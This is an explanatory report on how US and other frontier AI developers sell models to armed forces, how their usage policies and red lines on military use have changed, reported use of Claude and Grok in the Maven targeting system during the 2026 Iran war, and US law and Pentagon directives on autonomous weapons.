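# Frontier AI developers on military uses of AI and on regulating their own industry

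## What frontier developers sell to armed forces, and who oversees the developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta, and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's company xAI and its Grok models in February 2026. They sell mostly to businesses and the public, but armed forces have more recently become customers too. Governments now have to decide how closely to supervise companies whose products they also want to buy.

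The most important customer here is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense. It has called itself the Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, although only Congress can officially change its name (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth a combined $800 million, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

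### How a general-purpose model differs from a weapon system

Much military software does one job. For example, a computer-vision model trained on drone and satellite pictures to pick out vehicles is little use for anything else. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, can do many jobs. This is largely because language models learn from broad sources, such as web text, books and code, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

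The same model can fill in travel forms and summarise intercepted messages. Unlike a missile maker, the developer of a language model does not know what the buyer will do with it, so any limit on use has to come from rules, contract terms or technical safeguards.

Because the models are general-purpose, they are also useful to both sides in a war. Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked group had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, and CBS News reported it in *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

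### What armed forces use the models for

In a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in early 2026, Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks Claude performed for US national security agencies. Pentagon officials add logistics and office work. There is at least one reported case of each:

- Intelligence analysis: cameras and sensors collect far more than analysts can look at. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the Pentagon's Maven programme, described language models that absorb thousands of detections from computer-vision systems and find patterns in them over time, as CSIS recounts.
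- Operational planning: Pentagon leaders reportedly used Claude and other Anthropic tools to plan the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).
- Simulation: US forces use AI to generate many variations of a training scenario, much faster than staff could write them. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy puts exercises that leave AI out under budget review, RUSI notes.
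- Cyber operations: OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity model in November 2026. That month NATO operators built and ran AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) in an exercise, with the company's help, as Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reported.
- Logistics: the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said under oath that Grok supports forecasting for supply and maintenance, and medical supply lines. Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*, quotes the statement.
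- Office work: Pentagon officials have spoken proudly of using AI to write the department's reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

Supporting functions probably make up by far the largest share of this work by volume. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work, who said that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, routine and document-heavy. RUSI cautions against treating supporting functions as harmless for that reason. The US Defense Logistics Agency alone cites more than 200 uses of AI, and fuel, spare parts and ammunition affect what a force can do as much as its target lists do.

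### GenAI.mil

Most of the office work runs through GenAI.mil, a secure web portal that the Pentagon launched on 9 December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the only model at first, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026. Vincent reports that the Pentagon had also planned to add Claude but dropped it after a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified information, and OpenAI does not train its models on what users type into the military version of ChatGPT. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI says it is taking part because people who defend the country should have the best tools available.

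Use of GenAI.mil has grown fast. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) traces the first six months. By September, the portal had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It is harder to tell how much work these people do with it. Some published counts are of daily users, some are of weekly users, and some do not specify the period.

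Officials interviewed anonymously for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) disagreed about the value of GenAI.mil. One refuses to look at any staff product that has not gone through AI at least once. Another pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil cannot access the official's inbox or, in that official's experience, build agents. But the Pentagon had announced in May that personnel had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents.

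On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their technology on its classified networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to the defence secretary (2026) lists them: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The first three are frontier developers. Most of the others are better known for chips or cloud computing, and Reflection is a start-up that had not yet released a model.

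### Reported use in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. Almost everything on record about frontier models in this war concerns the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The platform grew out of an earlier programme, Project Maven.

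The platform brings satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents together on one map. In the Pentagon's own demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video. An operator selects the target, compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could strike it, orders the strike and then watches the result. Language models, added later, let the operator ask questions in ordinary English and get back summaries and proposed courses of action. One unnamed official estimated that computer vision increased targeting speed tenfold and that language models increased it a further fivefold.

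The scale of the bombing is better established. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March they had hit over 5,500, according to Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). Stanley told a conference that the total reached 13,000 in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The number of Maven users doubled between January and September, to over 100,000.

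The language model's own contribution is less clear. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the system, reported that Claude was embedded in Maven during the opening strikes, according to The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*. The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, says the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Defense One argues that Claude was an add-on that helped coordinate Maven's other parts and simplified the operator's work but did not recommend targets directly. The two accounts are compatible if "the system" means Maven as a whole, which is the more cautious reading.

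Grok's role is even less clear. In a sworn statement of June 2026, Stanley confirmed that Grok runs in Maven and credited the model with "greatly increased operational efficiency". Fields quotes the statement as saying that Grok enabled US forces to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, but in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report, the statement credits Maven. CSIS, writing after the war had begun, still described Anthropic as the supplier of Maven's language models to date. Stanley was also giving evidence in defence of an xAI data centre, so although the statement is good evidence that the military uses Grok, it is weak evidence of how much Grok did in the first four days of the war. By September the Pentagon had moved Maven off Claude altogether, and its operators were using ChatGPT and Grok.

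On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200, most of them children. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, that a fence had separated the two for about a decade, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had missed the change. RUSI calls this a human error with old data, but judges that AI tools almost certainly played some part in preparing the strike. Other press reports blame both over-reliance on AI and ignored warnings. None of these accounts traces the mistake to Claude. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

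### Partly and fully autonomous weapons

Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. That means Maven is not a fully autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets with no human decision in between. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is fully autonomous. It circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto a transmitter that matches its stored list, without anyone approving the particular target. The Harpy has no language model, so full autonomy does not depend on frontier AI.

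A partly autonomous weapon automates some steps but leaves the choice of target to a person. Anthropic cites weapons in use in Ukraine as an example. On some drones there, a pilot picks the target and software steers the final approach, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link.

Maven advises people who then order strikes, and is not itself a weapon of either kind. But its advice can come so fast that their approval means little. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence behind each target. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, worries more about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a human or a machine decides.

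### Who sets the limits, and who checks the developer

A developer could use a contract or its usage policy (the list of things customers may not do) to limit what a military customer does with its model. The military could also set limits through its own directives, or a legislature could set them.

The other question is who checks whether the developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, guards them against theft and reports honestly on what it finds. A company might accept every lawful military use of its models and still favour strict inspection of its laboratories, or it might refuse certain military uses and also resist inspection.

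Oversight of either kind can be weak or strong. The table sets out a rough scale, from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form of oversight | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own rule | The company | The company | Bad publicity, lost staff or customers |
| A joint pledge | Several companies, sometimes with a government | Each company, for itself | The same, plus pressure from the other signatories |
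| An audited pledge | Several companies, sometimes with a government | An outside auditor | An adverse finding, which the public may or may not see |
| A law with penalties | A legislature | A regulator or a court | Fines, damages or an order to stop |

The first three forms are self-regulation, because a company faces no legal penalty for breaking its word. A contract is hard to place on the scale. A court can enforce it, but usually only if one of the parties asks, and the parties can agree to change it without telling anyone else.

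Some real arrangements also don't fit a single row. The US government has a voluntary programme for testing new models, which resembles an audited pledge with the state as auditor. The National Security Agency, the US electronic spying service, has a key role in the programme and wants access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Parts of the agency also used Anthropic's Mythos 5 until the White House imposed limits in June, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

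The data centre case that produced Stanley's statement was brought under a law that carries penalties but has nothing to do with AI. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI under the Clean Air Act for running dozens of gas turbines without permits. xAI replies that the turbines are exempt because they are temporary and mobile. The Act lets an outside group sue a developer without the developer's consent, which no pledge allows. The Justice Department sided with xAI, telling the judge that Grok's availability was a matter of "paramount national security" and asking for the case to be thrown out, as E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* reported.

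Military sales and oversight are linked because the same government buys the models for its armed forces, promotes the companies as a national asset, and would have to write and enforce any law that binds them. A strict law could therefore reduce the government's own supply of models, and a developer that declines a military use is refusing the government that regulates it.

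## What each developer's published rules say about military use

Developers publish their limits on military use in principles, which cover what the company itself will build or sell, and in usage policies, which cover what customers may do with the product. Since early 2026, some have also announced red lines in statements about their dealings with the Pentagon. Red lines are uses they will not permit whatever the customer offers. These texts do not always match, and most have become looser since 2018. The rules that bind a defence ministry often differ from those an ordinary customer accepts.

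### Google

Google published its first rules, a set of principles, on 7 June 2018, days after confirming that it would not renew a military contract, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Under the contract, which was worth only a few million dollars, Google had supplied AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, the programme that later grew into the Maven Smart System. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and Google let the contract expire, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

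In that text Google named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

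Google added that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. So the 2018 principles did not ban military customers, although people often remember them that way. In December 2022, with the pledges still in force, Google won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud computing contract.

The weapons pledge depended heavily on the words "principal purpose". Google plainly could not build a missile guidance system under the pledge. It was much less clear whether it could sell a general-purpose model to an army that then used it to pick targets, since such a model's main purpose is not to injure people. Even Maven was a borderline case, because software that labels vehicles in drone footage injures nobody by itself, and whether it "directly facilitates" injury depends on what the air force does with the labels.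 Kelleher (2018) criticized the pledge as vague in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the list with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, set out the tenets in Google's *Responsible AI*. They justified the change by saying that AI had gone from a niche research topic to a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks of their own, and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

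Google still promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. The old text ruled out weapons projects however useful they might be, but Google can now approve one if it judges that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

The 2025 version also keeps a less noticed part of the 2018 text, with slightly different wording. In it, Google said it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something to order. That distinction fits what the company did a year later. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into digital instructions for a swarm of autonomous drones. Google told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was pulling out. Its official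 reason was a lack of "resourcing", but The Next Web reported that records reviewed by Bloomberg show the decision followed an internal ethics review.

In April, Google nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The Next Web infers from the two decisions that Google distinguishes selling access to a general model from building a particular weapon, but doubts that the distinction means much when the customer can use the model for any lawful purpose. That doubt is reasonable, because a model that can follow instructions and write code could help with much of what the swarm contest required. But Google's exit shows that its internal review can still stop a project, even with the weapons pledge gone. Google has not published the standard its reviewers applied, so outsiders cannot predict what they would stop next.

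Google's most recent public position comes from a spokesperson, not from the principles. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the company said it supports logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. It also endorsed what it called a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The statement does not define "appropriate" or make clear whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as to weapons.

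### OpenAI

OpenAI once had the clearest rule on military use of any large American developer. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The company then deleted "military and warfare" without announcing the change, Biddle reported in The Intercept (*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*).

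OpenAI said it changed the rule because the old wording was unclear. A spokesperson quoted in EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* said the company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on, and that nobody could tell whether the word "military" ruled such work out. Customers still could not use OpenAI's tools to harm people, develop weapons, carry out communications surveillance or destroy property. The explanation fairly accounts for why a blanket ban was awkward, but not for why OpenAI removed the ban instead of adding an exception for defensive work. The company also declined to clarify whether the remaining rule against harming others covered all military uses short of weapons development.

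The first big test of OpenAI's policy came on 4 December 2024, when the company announced a partnership with Anduril, an American maker of drones, sensors and military software. The companies said they would use OpenAI's models to help US and allied forces detect, assess and respond to attacking drones. OpenAI described the work as defensive and consistent with its policies because it aimed to protect people from attack. The policy's text does not distinguish between shooting down an unmanned drone and bombing a building. Both involve using a weapon, though most people would accept that they are different.

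By 2025 OpenAI had rewritten the policy again. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from that year forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use" and names conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The same list bars customers from using the services for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Unlike the weapons ban, this rule allows OpenAI to approve uses case by case, but the policy gives no criteria for approval.

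The companies' rules on surveillance have also differed. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* compared OpenAI's restriction on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" with Anthropic's broader ban, and noted that the word "unauthorized" may still allow legal monitoring. This could matter a good deal for government use, because governments can often authorise their own monitoring.

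OpenAI published the latest revision of its usage policy on 21 October 2026, and it took effect on 20 November. The change that drew most attention requires services that pass other people's requests directly to OpenAI's models to get the company's approval, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains. That change does not concern military use. A Chinese newswire item, Eastmoney's *OpenAI更新使用政策 自2026年11月20日起生效* (2026), adds that the revision was also meant to clarify the rules on sensitive uses of AI.

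OpenAI states its limits on military work most clearly in a separate announcement, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March. It lists three red lines. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology to carry out mass surveillance at home, to control autonomous weapons, or to automate high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The March update specified that the surveillance limit covers personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI wrote that several other frontier laboratories generally share these red lines, but the third goes beyond the two that Anthropic had insisted on. The contract itself may be less firm than the list, since it also allows the Pentagon to use the technology for "all lawful purposes".

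### Anthropic

Of the group, Anthropic has the most detailed weapons rules for ordinary customers. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. The company announced the policy on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). It described most of the changes as clarifications and said it had drawn on misuse seen over the previous year, including in weapons development and surveillance.

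Anthropic's current rules forbid customers to design, produce, modify or test weapons. Customers also may not develop or operate software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", or fit weapons to drones or other unmanned platforms. A separate section on surveillance bars tracking people without their consent, with examples that include facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management". A commercial customer therefore could not build anything like Maven on Claude.

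The policy also covers civilian machines. If Claude controls a drone, a vehicle or an industrial robot without a person approving each step, the customer must have a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also enforce its own safety limits, whatever the model outputs.

Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with government customers that "tailor use restrictions" to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The version of its *Usage Policy* that took effect on 6 June 2024 already contained this clause.

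The exceptions were fairly narrow at first. Anthropic said in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that carefully selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to work. Its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons still applied to those agencies. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower level on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

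Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page whose text was much the same in December 2025, lists what the company considers before granting an exception: whether the model suits the task, what the law lets the agency do, what safeguards are in place, how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has. OpenAI publishes less about its approvals, but outsiders cannot see how Anthropic applied its criteria to any one agency.

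By February 2026 Anthropic was describing a much wider arrangement. It said in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported all lawful uses of AI for national security except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A day earlier, Amodei had said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic's contracts with the department had never included those two uses.

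This is hard to reconcile with the help page. A reader relying on that page in late 2025 would have thought that selected agencies could use Claude for intelligence analysis and that the ban on using weapons still applied to them. Operational planning, which Amodei lists among Claude's existing tasks, goes well beyond intelligence analysis. The page does present foreign intelligence as an example, and Anthropic may have agreed to broader terms in unpublished contracts, but in that case the public description was well out of date.

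The two exclusions also differ in how long they are likely to last. Amodei rejects mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, an objection that better models would not change. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons is that today's models are not reliable enough. He says such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. Better models and proper oversight could therefore end the second exclusion without any change in Anthropic's principles.

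### Meta

Meta's position is unusual because it released its Llama models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The Llama licence includes an acceptable use policy that prohibits military and warfare applications, espionage, and work on items covered by US arms export rules. The version for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still has this wording.

On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen could use Llama anyway. Clegg said Oracle was using Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, and Scale AI was adapting it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta soon extended the permission to Britain, Canada, Australia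 and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to several more allies in Europe and Asia, as well as to NATO and EU institutions.

Meta kept its ban on military use but exempted its own side. Three days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military intelligence tool on an older Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had already released the model's weights and could not cut off access to them. In practice the ban mainly restrains users who care about the licence, and Meta has exempted many of the military users among them.

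### SpaceX and xAI

xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 was short. It told users to obey the law, not to cause critical harm to human life, and not to develop chemical or biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. It had no clause on conventional weapons, targeting or military customers. The company launched a set of products called Grok for Government that July, and it later accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms for classified work, as Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports.

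In 2018 Elon Musk signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Google DeepMind also signed it. Yet Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and xAI were competing in the drone swarm contest that Google was leaving. Competing does not necessarily break the pledge, because a swarm with a human commander may not be a fully autonomous weapon. But nothing in xAI's 2025 policy would have prevented the company from building one.

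### Microsoft

Microsoft trains its own models but is better known for selling cloud computing and OpenAI's technology. It has never promised not to work on weapons. In October 2018, a few months after Google's pledge, its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the people who defend the United States should have access to the country's best technology, including Microsoft's. According to Nolan, Microsoft and other companies have accepted lawful-use terms for classified work.

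Microsoft does have a rule on surveillance, and in 2025 it enforced the rule against a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. That August the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for the ministry unit. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and applies this principle in every country.

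Microsoft's principle protects civilians anywhere, whereas the surveillance red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced protect people in the United States or Americans. Both companies accept foreign intelligence work on everyone else. Although Microsoft's rule already existed, the company did not find the problem itself and acted only after journalists had published the story. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content, out of respect for privacy. Its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

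### Mistral

The French developer Mistral has released many of its models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows anyone, including an army, to download and use them for any purpose. Mistral has separate terms for customers of its hosted services.

Mistral's defence partnerships are a better guide to its position. In February 2025 it announced that it would develop AI for defence with Helsing, a German company that makes strike drones, and France's armed forces ministry has since signed a framework agreement to use Mistral's models. Mistral's downloadable models are as general as Llama, so their design does not fix their use. The Next Web says that European defence firms such as Helsing, in contrast to American practice, do fix a system's use in the design by building it for one purpose, which may be true of a finished Helsing product.

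### Chinese developers

For Chinese companies, the published rules and the evidence of military use need separate treatment, because they point in different directions.

DeepSeek, the best known of them abroad, used to have one of the strictest rules. The licence for its earlier models, including the first release of V3 in December 2024, forbade military use "in any way". In January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which has no restrictions on use, and it later moved V3 to the same licence. DeepSeek did not present this as a change of policy on military work. The MIT licence is popular with programmers because it is simple, and the military clause may have gone only because DeepSeek replaced the whole licence. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which also doesn't restrict military use.

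The evidence of use is fairly strong overall but weaker on particular systems. In October 2025 Reuters reported, after reviewing hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, that Chinese military bodies and their suppliers were working with DeepSeek's models. One example was a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that can drive itself in combat-support roles. Procurement notices and patents show what an army wants or what a supplier hopes to sell, but not that a system works or that troops have it.

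None of this establishes what the companies agreed to, because a military laboratory can download an open model without telling its maker, as the Chinese researchers did with Llama. But in June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The White House accused Alibaba of something similar that November, which Alibaba denied. The US government has access to unpublished intelligence but is also China's rival, so its claims deserve attention but do not settle the question. Chinese law also requires companies to assist state intelligence work when asked, which would limit what a published ban on military use could achieve even if a company wanted one.

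### The shared argument about democracies

Most of the American developers give some version of the same reason for working with armed forces, namely that democracies need to stay ahead in AI. They do not all make the same claim:

- Clegg, for Meta in November 2024, argued that it was in the interest of America and the wider democratic world for American open models to do better than China's.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said when announcing the Anduril partnership that the company supports US-led efforts to make sure the technology upholds democratic values.
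- Hassabis and Manyika wrote for Google in February 2025 that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments which share democratic values should build AI that "supports national security".
- Amodei wrote in February 2026 of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat "autocratic adversaries".

Amodei's position is the most directly military of the four. Google's concerns leadership in developing AI, and the post that sets it out never mentions weapons. Amodei also says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue for its position by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

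The argument is serious, because if autocratic states give their armed forces the best available models and democracies do not, the democracies could lose a war that they might otherwise have deterred. But it supports supplying democratic armies in general, and a developer cannot use it to decide which requests to refuse. Amodei starts from democratic values and concludes that Anthropic must refuse to help with mass domestic surveillance, while Google cited democratic values in the same post that dropped its surveillance pledge. The argument also leaves open which governments developers should supply. Meta answered with a list of allies. Microsoft supplied Israel, an American ally with an elected government, but later withdrew services over the surveillance of civilians.

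Mistral's case is a little different, since a European buyer may want both to stay ahead of China and to depend less on American companies.

### When the public rules do not apply to governments

Anthropic says that a government contract can replace parts of its usage policy. OpenAI's 2025 policy has a similar effect because it requires the company's approval for national security work, and Meta's does because it exempts named governments and their contractors. Google's classified agreement lets the government request changes to the model's safety settings, according to The Next Web. A ban in a public policy is therefore good evidence of what a company forbids private customers to do, but weak evidence of what it forbids the Pentagon to do.

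The table gives each developer's stated position. Where a company has separate rules for government customers, the entry says so.

| Developer | Uses excluded | Military uses accepted | Date of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No list of banned uses in the principles. Its spokesperson opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" | Logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and infrastructure defence; any lawful purpose under its classified agreement | Principles: 4 February 2025. Statement: 28 April 2026 |
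| OpenAI | All customers (2025 wording): weapons development, procurement or use. Pentagon: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, high-stakes automated decisions | National security work that OpenAI has approved | Current policy: 20 November 2026. Red lines: 28 February 2026, updated 2 March |
| Anthropic | Ordinary customers: weapons, targeting, battlefield management, tracking people without consent. US national security customers: mass domestic surveillance, fully autonomous weapons | All other lawful national security uses, under contract | Policy: 12 November 2026. The two exclusions: 26 February 2026 |
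| Meta (Llama) | All military use and espionage, except by exempted governments | Defence and national security work by the US, listed allies and their contractors | Llama 4 policy: April 2025. Exemptions: from 4 November 2024 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Critical harm to human life; weapons of mass destruction | Any lawful use, under its Pentagon agreement | xAI policy: January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Mass surveillance of civilians in any country | Military work in general; any lawful use on classified US networks | Statement: 25 September 2025 |
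| Mistral (open models) | None in the Apache 2.0 licence | Any; defence work with Helsing and the French armed forces ministry | Helsing partnership: February 2025 |
| DeepSeek (open models) | None in the MIT licence; earlier licences barred all military use | No stated position; the licence permits any use | R1 licence: January 2025 |

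## What the law already permits and forbids in military AI

Google, xAI and Microsoft have accepted terms that let the Pentagon use their technology for any lawful purpose. Those terms rule out only what the law forbids, which is less than many people assume. Warren told the defence secretary in July 2026 that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. US surveillance law is much more developed, but it largely does not cover data the government buys.

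### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department issued it in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

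The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets on its own once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

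The directive does not define "appropriate". According to a Congressional Research Service (2026) primer for Congress, the US government interprets human judgment as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. An officer who sends a fully autonomous weapon like the Harpy to hunt for radars in one area for one hour could meet that requirement.

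Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The reviewers consider, among other things, whether the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, stop or request instructions. They also look at testing and the legal review. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles.

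Officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. That could mean that the exemptions are wide, or that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it grants a waiver.

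None of this is a ban. When the 2023 version came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive also leaves out some of the military uses that matter most for frontier developers. It does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, and because it covers weapons, advisory software such as Maven falls outside the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the directive. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that are technically able to act on their own count as semi-autonomous only because policy tells operators to use them that way. A new order could be enough to make those weapons autonomous.

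The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. A week after the memorandum was signed, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could put US troops and allies at risk, and asked what would protect them if the department shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

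Yearly reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but they also give the department a regular occasion to loosen the rules without a vote in Congress. Any contract that relies on the directive as a safeguard could then offer less protection.

### Distinction and proportionality

Unlike the directive, the law of armed conflict binds every state, and it applies to all weapons, with or without AI. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian property, and aim only at the former. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target.

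These duties fall on people, so a fully autonomous weapon does not have to weigh proportionality itself if the commander can do so in advance for everything it might hit. That judgment is fairly easy for a radar-hunting drone over open sea. It gets harder the longer a weapon searches and the more civilians live in the area, because the facts the commander relied on may have changed by the time the weapon strikes. At some point the use becomes unlawful, but the law sets no general time limit and does not require a person to approve each target.

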